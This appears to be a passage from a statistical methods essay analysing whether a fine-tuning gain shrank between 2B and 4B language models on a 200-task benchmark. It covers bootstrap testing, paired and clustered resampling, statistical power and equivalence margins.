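Step 6 counts how many of the values are zero or below, without shifting them first. This amounts to checking whether a confidence interval excludes zero. If fewer than 2.5% of the values are zero or below, the 2.5th percentile, which is the lower end of the 95% interval, is positive, and so is the rest of the interval.

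Alternatively, the analyst can subtract 3.5 points from every simulated value, so that the values center on zero as the null hypothesis requires. The p-value is then the share of shifted values that are at least as large as the observed shrinkage of 3.5 points. This is the same as the share of original values that are at least 7.0 points. *evalci* uses this method for its bootstrap tests.

Counting past zero therefore measures the tail at least 3.5 points below the center, and shifting measures the tail at least 3.5 points above it. These tails are equal if the distribution is symmetric. Each model's gain is slightly skewed because the procedure wins many more tasks than it loses, but the skews are similar in size and almost cancel when one gain is subtracted from the other. Strozzi's paper describes his resampling but not his way of counting, which doesn't affect this result because both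 methods give about 0.184.

The methods often agree in practice too. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, ran both on pairs of translation systems. For one pair with close scores, 13 resamples fell past zero, and 14 passed the observed difference after shifting. For a pair with no significant difference, the counts were 269 and 275. Across all 66 pairs of Spanish-to-English systems, the methods gave the same conclusions at the 0.05 level on each of four measures of translation quality.

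The two methods give different p-values when the distribution is skewed. For example, the 4B model alone gained 14 tasks and lost one. Direct calculation gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00009 for counting past zero and about 0.0011 for shifting, which is twelve times as large. The exact McNemar test gives 0.00049. All three are far below 0.05, so the choice of method doesn't change the conclusion about this gain, but a similar difference around p = 0.03 could.

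Mixing the two methods is a mistake. If an analyst doesn't shift the values but still counts how many are at least as large as the observed shrinkage, the p-value will be about 0.5 whatever the data, so a true shrinkage of 40 points would look no more significant than one of 3.5.

Hall and Wilson wrote *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing* (1991) partly because this kind of mistake had appeared in an influential article. Their example uses 20 temperature readings with a mean of 454.6°C and a standard error of about 4.0. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is 440°C, which is more than three and a half standard errors below the observed mean, so any reasonable test should reject it. Measuring the resampled means' distances from 440 gave a 5% threshold of 21.0 degrees, larger than the observed difference of 14.6, so the test failed to reject. Measuring them from 454.6, which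 has the same effect as shifting, lowered the threshold to 7.4 degrees, and the test rejected easily. Measuring from the hypothesized mean loses more power the further that mean is from the truth.

Their first guideline is therefore to resample in a way that reflects the null hypothesis, even if the data clearly don't. The second is to divide each resampled difference by the standard error computed from that resample, then compare the result with the observed difference divided by the observed standard error. This brings the test's actual false positive rate closer to its stated rate. Hall and Wilson expect it to change the conclusion only in borderline cases, and 0.191 is not borderline.

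Another way to simulate the null hypothesis is a permutation test, which swaps results between the two things being compared instead of drawing tasks with replacement. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, favor it for comparing automatic measures of summary quality. They describe the bootstrap, which they credit to a 1993 textbook by Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani, as an indirect test because it estimates how much a difference varies and infers significance from that estimate. In their simulations, the permutation test was better at detecting real differences.

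A permutation test fits Strozzi's question less well than the bootstrap. It assumes that under the null hypothesis the results are exchangeable, meaning that it wouldn't matter which model produced which. Two models can have the same gain without their results being exchangeable. If one gains 30 tasks and loses 17 while the other gains 14 and loses one, both have a gain of 13, but the first model's results vary much more. Strozzi's models have 40 and 15 discordant tasks, so swapping their results would test whether they respond to the procedure in the same way overall, which is a stronger claim than having equal gains. The bootstrap resamples each model separately, which preserves the difference in variability.

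### Choosing the direction in advance

A one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis when D is more than about 1.64 standard errors above zero, which happens 5% of the time if there is no real change. An analyst who chooses the direction of the test after seeing which model gained more will reject whenever D is more than about 1.64 standard errors from zero on either side. The false positive rate is then 10%, twice what the analyst reports.

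This is easy to write into a program, though it sounds like something nobody would do openly. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), a study of whether machine-generated text helps to train small models, reports one-sided p-values "in the direction of the observed effect". If a method scored higher, the program counted the resamples in which its advantage was zero or negative, and if it scored lower, the program counted those in which its advantage was zero or positive. A p-value calculated this way can't be much above 0.5.

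The effect on that study's conclusions is modest. It compares two ways of generating the text on seven tasks and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four of these comparisons have p-values below 0.001. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or 0.000999, so no resample can have crossed zero in any of the four. Doubling these p-values to make them two-sided gives about 0.002, which is still strong evidence. The fifth significant result, on a test of world knowledge, has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, and it would lose its significance in a two-sided test if that p-value is above 0.025. The study's comparisons with its baseline model avoid the problem because they test whether a 95% interval excludes zero, and such an interval covers both directions.

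Confusing one-sided and two-sided p-values can also distort comparisons between statistical methods. Graham and colleagues examined an earlier paper that many researchers had cited as evidence that the bootstrap finds significant differences too readily. As published, the paper's bootstrap program was effectively one-sided, while its permutation test was two-sided. When Graham and colleagues doubled the bootstrap's p-values, the two methods gave extremely close results, and the bootstrap became slightly more conservative in two of the five comparisons. They couldn't tell whether the error was in the experiments or only in the published description.

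Strozzi's hypothesis has a natural direction, but his records don't show that he chose that direction in advance. His internal report on the 4B model is dated 28 April 2026, and his report on the significance tests is dated 6 May. By then he knew the procedure gain was smaller at 4B.

The choice of models raises a similar concern. Three fine-tuned models make three pairs, and the 2B and 4B models are the only pair in which the larger model has the smaller gain. The choice is easy to defend because these are the two strongest models, where saturation should appear first. An analyst who searched a longer list of models for a falling gain and tested only the pair that showed it would be much more likely to find one by chance.

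This does not change the conclusion here, because the result is not significant in either a one-sided or a two-sided test. It would have mattered if the one-sided p-value had been 0.04. A researcher can avoid the question by writing down the pair, the direction and the threshold before running the newer model, or by reporting a two-sided p-value.

### When only a few tasks change

The bootstrap can only reuse outcomes that are already in the data. If a model passes every task, every resample also has a perfect score, so the bootstrap estimates zero uncertainty. It also underestimates uncertainty, though less severely, when very few tasks are discordant.

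In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) reports a case where a bootstrap interval and an exact test led to different conclusions. He gave two small models 72 programming tasks and tested whether they did better with a second attempt whenever a quick check rejected the first. For Gemma 4 E4B, the second attempt gained five tasks and lost none, an improvement of 6.9 points. The bootstrap interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant. Rykhtik chose the exact test as his formal criterion before collecting the data, and he warns that a bootstrap interval above zero is not independent proof of an improvement.

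Since no task got worse, no resample can have a negative gain. A resample has zero gain only if it misses all five improved tasks, which has probability (67/72)⁷², or about 0.0056. Counting the resamples with a gain of zero or less therefore gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0056. The exact test gives a p-value more than five times as large: 1/32, or about 0.031, the probability that all five changed tasks improve if each is equally likely to improve or get worse. Shifting the resampled gains to center on zero, as the null hypothesis assumes, gives 0.027, which is much closer to the exact result.

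Resampling is more reliable for Strozzi's 4B model, which has 15 discordant tasks, but only one of them is a loss. About 37% of the resamples omit that task and so contain no losses. An exact 95% interval for the true loss rate runs from almost zero to 2.8%, and the upper limit is equivalent to between five and six tasks in 200. If the model had lost five tasks and gained 18, its gain would still be 6.5 points but would be more variable, and the p-value for the shrinkage would rise from 0.18 to 0.20. The p-value changes little because most of the variance of D comes from the 2B model, which has many discordant tasks.

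Small benchmarks cause problems even when discordant tasks aren't rare. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often different kinds of interval contain the true pass rate. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using a normal distribution for averages over many tasks.) So that they would know the true rates, they chose 100 at random and simulated 200 benchmarks for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.

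In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both the usual formula and the bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples, produced intervals that missed the true value too often. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. When the researchers simulated two models answering the same questions, the intervals from every method except the Bayesian ones contained the true value far too rarely on the smallest benchmarks. They decline to name a benchmark size at which the problem disappears, since that depends on the data. Strozzi's 200 tasks are twice their largest simulated benchmark, and they didn't simulate a difference between two gains, so their results suggest the direction of the error in his test more than its size.

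Work on simpler problems has found similar results. In *On Bootstrap Tests of Hypotheses*, Loh and Zheng (2009) studied one- and two-sample tests on data from normal and exponential distributions. The bootstrap tests usually rejected a true null hypothesis more often than their stated level, and in many cases a larger sample didn't correct this.

When bootstrap intervals are too narrow, the p-values are too small and a shrinkage looks more certain than it is, which is a reason to distrust a bootstrap p-value of 0.04 from a small benchmark. This bias can't explain why Strozzi's test found no significant shrinkage, because a more accurate test would probably give a p-value slightly above 0.191.

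For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals. These start from a prior, which describes how plausible each pass rate is before seeing the data, and update it with the results. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, keeps the calculation simple and prevents the estimated uncertainty from falling to zero when an outcome never occurs in the data.

The same approach works for Strozzi's counts. Each task is either gained, lost or unchanged. With a uniform prior over the rates of these outcomes, updating amounts to adding one imaginary task of each kind to each model's results. The 2B model then has 31 gained, 11 lost and 161 unchanged, and the 4B model has 15, two and 186. By a normal approximation, the probability that the true gain did not shrink is about 0.17. Unlike a p-value, this is the probability that the hypothesis is true, given the prior.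 The odds are therefore nearly five to one that the procedure gain is smaller on the 4B model, but the difference may be too small to matter.

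## Tasks shared by both models, and tasks that share a skill

Strozzi's resampling does not account for both models having answered the same 200 tasks. It also treats the tasks as independent, although they come in groups of five that share a skill. Ignoring the shared tasks could have made the p-value of 0.191 too high or too low, while ignoring the shared skills probably made it too low.

### Why shared tasks matter

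Let *a* be the amount by which sampling error moves the older model's gain away from its true value, and *b* the same for the newer model. The error in the shrinkage is *a* − *b*, and its square is *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. Averaging over many imaginary benchmarks gives

Var(D) = Var(G older) + Var(G newer) − 2 Cov(G older, G newer).

The covariance, Cov, is the average of *ab*. It is positive if the two gains tend to be too high or too low together, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. Independent resampling treats it as zero. If the true covariance is positive, the standard error of D is then too large, and the test is too likely to miss real shrinkage. If the true covariance is negative, the standard error is too small, and the test is too likely to report shrinkage.

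The covariance depends on which tasks the two models gain and lose. Score each task +1, −1 or 0 for each model, as before, and multiply the two scores. The product is +1 where both models gain the task or both lose it, −1 where one gains a task that the other loses, and 0 everywhere else. Then

Cov = (average product − G older × G newer) / *n*.

Joint resampling takes care of this without any formula:

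1. Make a table with one row per task and four outcomes in each row, one for each model with and without the intervention.
2. Draw 200 rows at random, with replacement, keeping the four outcomes together.
3. Compute both models' gains on those rows and subtract the newer model's from the older model's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, then read off the p-value and interval as in the independent version.

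Suppose both models gain the same task. If a joint draw picks it three times, both gains rise by the same amount and D does not change. Independent draws might pick it three times for one model and never for the other, which would move D by 1.5 points.

*Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) studies systems that recognize what people in photographs are doing with objects. It uses joint resampling for a quantity of the same form as D. That quantity is the gap between two systems under one scoring method minus their gap under another. In each of 2,000 rounds, the study resamples the images once and uses that sample for every system and scoring method.

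Independent resampling is appropriate when the models answered different tasks, for instance if a laboratory tested each on its own random subset of a large benchmark. It is also the only option when nobody can match the results task by task. *evalci* includes unpaired tests for this situation and applies them to nine models whose total MMLU scores are public but whose individual answers are not. Its justification is that some questions are harder for every model, so the covariance is probably positive, which would make an unpaired test conservative. This argument is sound for scores but less secure for gains.

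### How much pairing usually helps

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) charted many models' results on each question of a programming benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. Models with similar overall accuracy also did similarly on individual questions, which Wang attributes to their similar training data and methods.

A paired comparison subtracts two models' results on each question before averaging, which removes much of this shared variation. By Wang's rule of thumb, the variance of a paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. That is roughly half the variance of an unpaired difference between two similar models, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% would need to differ by about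 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, but by only eight in a paired one.

The benefit of pairing varies a lot between comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) made 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. Pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. Pairing also doesn't always change the conclusion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions, and five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple tests, with or without pairing.

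These figures are all for scores, and correlated scores don't guarantee correlated gains. A task that both models fail with and without the procedure makes their scores more alike but adds nothing to either model's gain. However, a model can gain only on tasks it failed without the procedure, so if both models fail the same tasks without it, their gains will often be on the same tasks too.

### The range of possible results for Strozzi's models

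Strozzi's paper doesn't report how much the two models' gains and losses overlap, but the counts reconstructed from Opus's marking limit the possible overlap. The 2B model gained 30 tasks and lost 10, while the 4B model gained 14 and lost one.

The overlap most favourable to finding shrinkage puts all 14 of the 4B model's gains among the 2B model's 30, and its one loss among the 2B model's 10. The average product is then 15/200 = 0.075. Subtracting 0.10 × 0.065 leaves 0.0685, so

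Var(D) = (0.190 + 0.071 − 2 × 0.0685) / 200 = 0.00062,

and the standard error is 2.5 points instead of 3.6. In the least favourable overlap, the 4B model gains all ten tasks that the 2B model lost and loses one that the 2B model gained. The average product is −11/200, and the standard error rises to 4.4 points.

A more plausible case lies in between. Without the procedure, the 2B model failed 37 tasks and the 4B model failed 16. The 2B model gained 30 of its 37. If the 4B model's 16 failures were all among those 37, about 11 of its 14 gains would be on tasks that the 2B model also gained.

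| Overlap between the models' gains and losses | Correlation between gains | Standard error of D | One-sided p-value, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to finding shrinkage | 0.59 | 2.5 points | 0.08 |
| 4B failures all among the 2B failures | 0.42 | 2.9 points | 0.11 |
| No correlation, as in independent resampling | 0 | 3.6 points | 0.17 |
| Least favourable | −0.53 | 4.4 points | 0.21 |

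The result is not significant at the 5% level, however much the two models' tasks overlap. Significance would require a correlation of about 0.73, but the highest possible with these counts is 0.59. The result is also not significant under the original scoring, with p-values from about 0.08 to 0.25.

The best case is easy to check without variances. Every task that the 4B model gained or lost cancels against the same change in the 2B model. This leaves 16 tasks that count towards shrinkage and nine that count against it. If the true gains were equal, each of these 25 tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the exact chance of 16 or more counting towards shrinkage would be 0.11. The table gives a slightly lower figure, 0.08, because it uses a normal approximation, which is rough with so few tasks.

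Independent resampling didn't hide a significant result, though it may well have made the test less precise. Strozzi released the logs of every answer, so anyone can calculate the actual overlap instead of relying on these limits. Miller encourages researchers to publish the correlation between two models' scores whenever they compare them. For a test of shrinkage, the useful correlation is between the task-by-task gains.

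### Tasks that share a skill

Each skill has only one written procedure, so the quality of Opus's procedure for recognizing false dilemmas may raise or lower scores on all five tasks that test that skill. Statisticians call such a group of tasks a cluster. If scores within each cluster do rise or fall together, the 200 tasks provide less information than 200 unrelated tasks would.

In 2024, Miller borrowed clustered standard errors from the social sciences for evaluating language models. Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages, which violates the independence assumption behind both the usual standard error formula and an ordinary bootstrap. For Anthropic models on the reading benchmark DROP, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has each math problem in several languages,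 but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading benchmark.

For clusters of equal size, a simple formula gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of tasks per cluster and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same cluster. If ρ is zero, clustering does not change the variance. If ρ is 1, the five tasks on a skill give no more information than one, and the variance is five times as large.

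For D, ρ has to describe the difference between the two models' gains on each task. A skill adds to ρ only if the procedure helps one model more than the other on that skill. The table below adjusts the standard error of 3.6 points from independent resampling for several assumed values of ρ.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of unrelated tasks | Standard error of D | One-sided p-value, ignoring ties |
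|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 3.6 points | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 167 | 4.0 points | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 143 | 4.3 points | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 111 | 4.8 points | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 67 | 6.3 points | 0.29 |

Part of the real value can be calculated from the 4B model's procedure gain for each skill, which Strozzi lists under the original scoring. Two skills gained 40 points, nine gained 20, 25 didn't change and four lost 20. The variance of these 40 averages is 0.0195. If tasks on the same skill were no more alike than tasks on different skills, it would be about 0.0167, one-fifth of the variance between single tasks. The ratio of the two variances gives a design effect of 1.17, or ρ ≈ 0.04.

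That is a small correction, but the estimate depends on only 17 discordant tasks and could easily be off by several hundredths. The estimate also covers only the 4B model, while most of the uncertainty in D comes from the 2B model. If the same ρ applied to D, the p-value would rise from 0.17 to about 0.185. Even with the most favourable overlap between the two models, the p-value would be about 0.10.

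The correction is modest mainly because the clusters are small. Kotawala applied the same formula to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose 12,032 questions fall into 14 subjects of about 859 each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation within subjects was 0.036, which produced a design effect of 31.5 because the subjects were so large. Detecting the gap between the two models reliably would take 432 unrelated questions, or 13,621 after correcting for clustering by subject, which is more than the benchmark has. With five tasks per cluster, the same correlation would give a design effect of 1.14.

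Large clusters don't always matter so much. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a whole unit when estimating the uncertainty in a leaderboard's combined score. This raised the standard error for the top-ranked model by about 3%.

### Resampling whole skills

The bootstrap can account for clusters without an estimate of ρ. In each round, the analyst draws 40 skills with replacement and keeps all five tasks for each skill, along with both models' outcomes on them. The rest of the calculation stays the same. This accounts for both the shared tasks and the shared skills, so it would be the natural way to rerun Strozzi's test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which asks each question in several paraphrases, resamples whole questions for the same reason.

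Whether to resample skills depends on what the result should apply to. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of model leaderboards, discusses this choice for SWE-bench, whose tasks come from a small number of software projects. If a new version of the benchmark would keep the same mix of projects, the analyst should draw tasks separately within each project (stratified resampling). Drawing whole projects instead accounts for effects shared by all tasks in a project.

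For Strozzi's benchmark, stratified resampling would test whether the gain shrank on these 40 skills. A claim about procedures in general requires resampling whole skills, which would test whether the gain shrinks on skills of this kind. Even then, treating the 40 skills as a random draw from all reasoning skills is generous, because Strozzi chose them by hand.

Stratified resampling understates the variance by a fifth when each group has only five tasks, because the simulated draws vary around the average of those five tasks rather than the skill's true average. Multiplying the variance by 5/4 corrects this.

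Resampling whole groups, by contrast, requires many groups. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which tests whether telling a model to act as a particular kind of scientist improves its answers, describes the method as unstable with fewer than eight. *SOTA or Luck?* has 12 groups, the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and still treats its results as a stress test. The method is safer with 40 skills.

The choice of groups can also change the result. When Kotawala ignored clustering, MMLU-Pro had too few questions to separate four of nine neighbouring pairs of models. The number of such pairs rose to six with subjects as clusters, five with each subject split in half, and nine with clusters based on difficulty. It stayed at four with random clusters, as it should. Strozzi's skills also belong to broader categories, such as logical fallacies, cognitive biases and spatial reasoning. If the procedures help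 one model more across a whole category, resampling skills will still understate the uncertainty, but he names only five categories, which is too few to resample.

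## Power, and what a non-significant result allows

Strozzi's test found no significant shrinkage in the procedure gain from the 2B model to the 4B model. The gain may have held steady, or it may have fallen by an amount too small to detect with 200 tasks. The test's power, the probability of a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size, determines how small a shrinkage it could have detected.

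Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, illustrate power with an example in which 65% of all people prefer the second of two dialogue systems. A test on 100 people would detect that preference more than 80% of the time, but a test on 25 people would do so only about 30% of the time. By convention, researchers aim for power of at least 80%.

### The power of Strozzi's test

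A one-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the estimated shrinkage is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. The standard error of D is 3.6 points, so the estimate has to exceed 5.9 points. If the true shrinkage is D, then

power = Φ(D / SE − 1.645),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For a true shrinkage of 3.5 points, this is Φ(0.97 − 1.645) = 0.25. If the gain really had fallen by the amount Strozzi observed, a test like his would have missed it three times out of four.

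A test's minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect it detects 80% of the time. For a one-sided test, this is (1.645 + 0.842) × SE, where Φ(0.842) = 0.80, or about 9.0 points here. The 2B model's procedure gain was 10.0 points, so the test could reliably detect only a loss of nearly all of that gain. For a two-sided test, the multiplier is 2.80 and the minimum is 10.1 points, so the test would miss even a complete loss slightly more than 20% of the time.

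The same formula gives the number of tasks needed. Let *v* be the variance of D for a single task, which is 0.190 for the 2B model's gain plus 0.071 for the 4B model's. Then

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *v* / D² = 6.18 × 0.261 / 0.035² ≈ 1,300.

| True shrinkage | Chance of detecting it with 200 tasks | Tasks needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 14% | 4,000 |
| 3.5 points | 25% | 1,300 |
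| 5 points | 40% | 650 |
| 7 points | 62% | 330 |
| 9 points | 80% | 200 |

These calculations assume that the share of discordant tasks stays the same and that the two models' gains are independent. Joint resampling would probably do better. If the correlation between the gains is 0.42, as in the earlier plausible case, the power at 3.5 points rises to about 34% and the number of tasks needed falls to about 830. Similarity between tasks that test the same skill would raise that number again.

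Card and colleagues warn against computing power from the observed effect. Power computed this way only restates the p-value, so an estimate that just reaches p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of 50%. The 25% is therefore not evidence that a real shrinkage went undetected. The nine-point minimum is more useful because it depends on the number of tasks and the noise, and would have been much the same whatever shrinkage Strozzi had found.

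Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the true shrinkage were 3.5 points, only estimates above 5.9 points would be significant with 200 tasks, and those estimates would average about 8.1 points, more than twice the true value. Card and colleagues call this a Type-M (magnitude) error.

### Why a difference between gains needs so many tasks

The 2B model's gain is easy to detect. With a variance of 0.190 per task and a true gain of 10 points, the formula gives a sample size of about 120 tasks. Detecting the 3.5-point shrinkage takes eleven times as many, partly because a second model adds noise but mostly because the effect is much smaller.

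Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction. Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) compares an interaction with the main effect, which is the average effect across both groups. Here the groups are the two models and the effect is the procedure gain.

He first compares the standard errors. With *N* observations split evenly, the main effect is a difference between two averages, each based on half the data, so its standard error is 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of single observations. The interaction combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the data, so its standard error is 4σ/√*N*. He then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Its ratio to its standard error is therefore a quarter as large, and because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size,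 reaching the same power takes 4² = 16 times the data. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for the interaction, and its statistically significant estimates of the interaction are on average more than three times too large.

The doubled standard error follows from the design if the groups are the same size and equally noisy, but the halved effect is an assumption about what researchers usually study. In the 2023 follow-up to that post, Gelman shows how the required sample size changes with this assumption. If the effects in the two groups are 25 and 15, estimating the interaction takes 16 times as much data as estimating the main effect. If they are 30 and 10, it takes four times as much, and if they are 40 and zero, it takes no more.

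Strozzi's gains of 10.0 and 6.5 points average 8.25 points, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The shrinkage between them is 3.5 points, with a standard error twice as large. This shrinkage is 42% of the average gain, slightly less than Gelman assumes. Detecting it therefore takes about 22 times as many tasks as detecting the average gain.

The calculation can also start from the older model's gain alone, as the research-methods blog Data Colada does for psychology experiments. If a study has 80% power to find an effect, a second study with the same number of people per condition has 51% power to show that a new circumstance eliminates it. If the circumstance reduces the effect by 70%, the second study needs four times as many people per condition. Strozzi's gain fell by 35%, which is half that reduction, so the requirement quadruples again, to 16 times. The actual factor is eleven because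 the 4B model's gain is less noisy than the 2B model's.

A benchmark big enough to show that a method works is usually too small to show that the method works less well on the next model.

### Benchmarks with too few tasks

Many language benchmarks have been too small even to compare scores. Card and colleagues examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that was a standard measure of progress in 2020. For each test, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best model that researchers could detect 80% of the time, and compared this with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

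| GLUE test | Examples | Minimum detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical gain claimed as a new record was much too small to detect reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test. The researchers estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons had adequate power.

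Even a large benchmark may not separate models with similar scores. *evalci* compared nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, all of them between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for the 36 possible comparisons. A paired test might separate more of the models.

Miller works through an example in which detecting a three-point difference between two models' scores takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Collecting several answers per question can make up for having fewer questions if a model's answers vary between attempts. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang estimates that on HumanEval averaging can reduce the paired threshold from eight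 points to between two and four. Averaging wouldn't have helped in Strozzi's setup, because his models always chose the most likely next word and would mostly have given the same answers each time.

*evalci* also calculates power, but only for a difference between two scores. For a difference between gains, a researcher can use the formula above or the simulation that Card and colleagues recommend. In the simulation, the researcher assumes a true effect, generates thousands of artificial datasets, runs the planned test on each and counts how often the result is significant. Card and colleagues advise repeating this for a range of assumed effects, since nobody knows the true effect in advance.

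### Showing that a gain did not shrink

More tasks would make a real shrinkage easier to detect, but a non-significant result would still not show that the gain had held steady. Showing that requires an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses a margin, *m*, and the null hypothesis becomes that the true difference is at least *m* in either direction.

The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The first tests whether the difference is above −*m*, and the second tests whether it is below +*m*. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

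Machine learning researchers often claim equivalence but rarely test it properly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one stored with less numerical precision to save memory, performs as well as the original. None of the claims came with a numerical margin set in advance.

In his own experiment, two compression methods scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Only the first compressed model was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second was right on 8.5%. These disagreements nearly cancel in the total, but they all add noise, so the number of problems needed to detect a difference depends on how often two models disagree and not on how hard the benchmark is.

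Singh calculates that a test for equivalence within two points on MMLU typically requires 2,164 questions to reach 80% power, assuming no true difference. This is too few, because his formula accounts for failure at only one end of the margin, while an equivalence test can fail at either. With 2,164 questions the power is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 3,000.

#### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest difference that would matter to someone. Researchers justify it in several ways:

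- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points to test whether the eight models in its "ceiling" group are equivalent on a measure called fidelity deviation. The gap between this group and the "high-fidelity" group is 30 to 48 points, so a difference of five would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The study also reports results for three and seven points.
- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.
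- *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses ten points, the tolerance within which its designers had set the puzzles' difficulty. Four models did significantly better in one language than the other, but by at most 4.8 points, so the study calls their results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

None of these margins suits a test of shrinkage. Ten points is reasonable for *NOLLI*, but on Strozzi's benchmark, losing the 2B model's entire gain would then count as no change. A margin of five points, half the older gain, is easier to defend. A laboratory could also base the margin on costs, by asking how small the gain would have to be before it stopped using the method.

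#### What Strozzi's results rule out

The 90% interval for D runs from −2.4 to 9.4 points, so it does not fit within a margin of five points either way. No estimate of D could have made it fit, because with 200 tasks the interval is almost 12 points wide and the margin allows only ten. A test for saturation needs only the upper limit to fall below five points, since a larger gain on the newer model would be no cause for concern. Even this test would have passed only if the estimated gain had been about a point larger on the newer model than on the older one. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true gain hasn't changed, the benchmark would need about 650 tasks.

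The 95% interval for the fine-tuning gain on the 4B model starts at 3.0 points, which rules out a gain of zero. The gain is also unlikely to have shrunk by more than 9.4 points. It may still have fallen by more than half, stayed the same or grown slightly.

The 9.4 points is a bound read off the data after the fact, not a margin that the experiment passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound. Such a bound rules out larger effects but does not establish equivalence, and the paper treats the result as inconclusive if the bound is larger than any margin a reasonable person would have chosen. Strozzi's result is inconclusive by that standard.

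*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends that whenever a test detects nothing, researchers report how large a change it could have missed. Rykhtik follows a similar practice in his study of second attempts on 72 programming tasks. He decided beforehand that ten points would be a meaningful effect, and his most conservative intervals all include zero, +10 and −10. He therefore claims neither that one method is better nor that they are equivalent.

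### Whether the lift really rose

Strozzi bases his conclusion that fine-tuning is not saturated largely on the lift, which rose from 4.0 points on the 2B model to 7.5 on the 4B model. He acknowledges that 200 tasks are too few to show whether the procedure gain shrank, but says the rise in lift is "robust to the same noise" because each lift is measured against a different base model.

The arithmetic points the other way. In terms of the four procedure gains,

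rise in lift = (2B gain before − 4B gain before) − (2B gain after − 4B gain after) = 7.0 − 3.5 = 3.5 points.

The second bracket is D, the shrinkage that Strozzi could not distinguish from chance. The rise in lift includes all of D's noise, plus the noise from two more gains in the first bracket. Separate baselines would reduce the uncertainty only if their errors happened to cancel those of the fine-tuned models.

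The size of the extra noise depends on the share of tasks that were discordant for the base models, which Strozzi doesn't report. The share was 20% and 7.5% for the fine-tuned models, and the base 4B model's pass rates are consistent with anything from 1% to 31%, so 15% to 20% for each base model is plausible but still an assumption. If it holds and the errors in all four gains are independent, the results are as follows.

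| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error, 15% discordant | Standard error, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B lift | 4.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 4B lift | 7.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Rise in lift | 3.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

The rise is about 0.6 standard errors above zero, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.26. The 95% interval is roughly −7 to 14 points. Detecting a rise of this size 80% of the time would take around 3,000 tasks. The 2B model's lift is also less than one standard error from zero.

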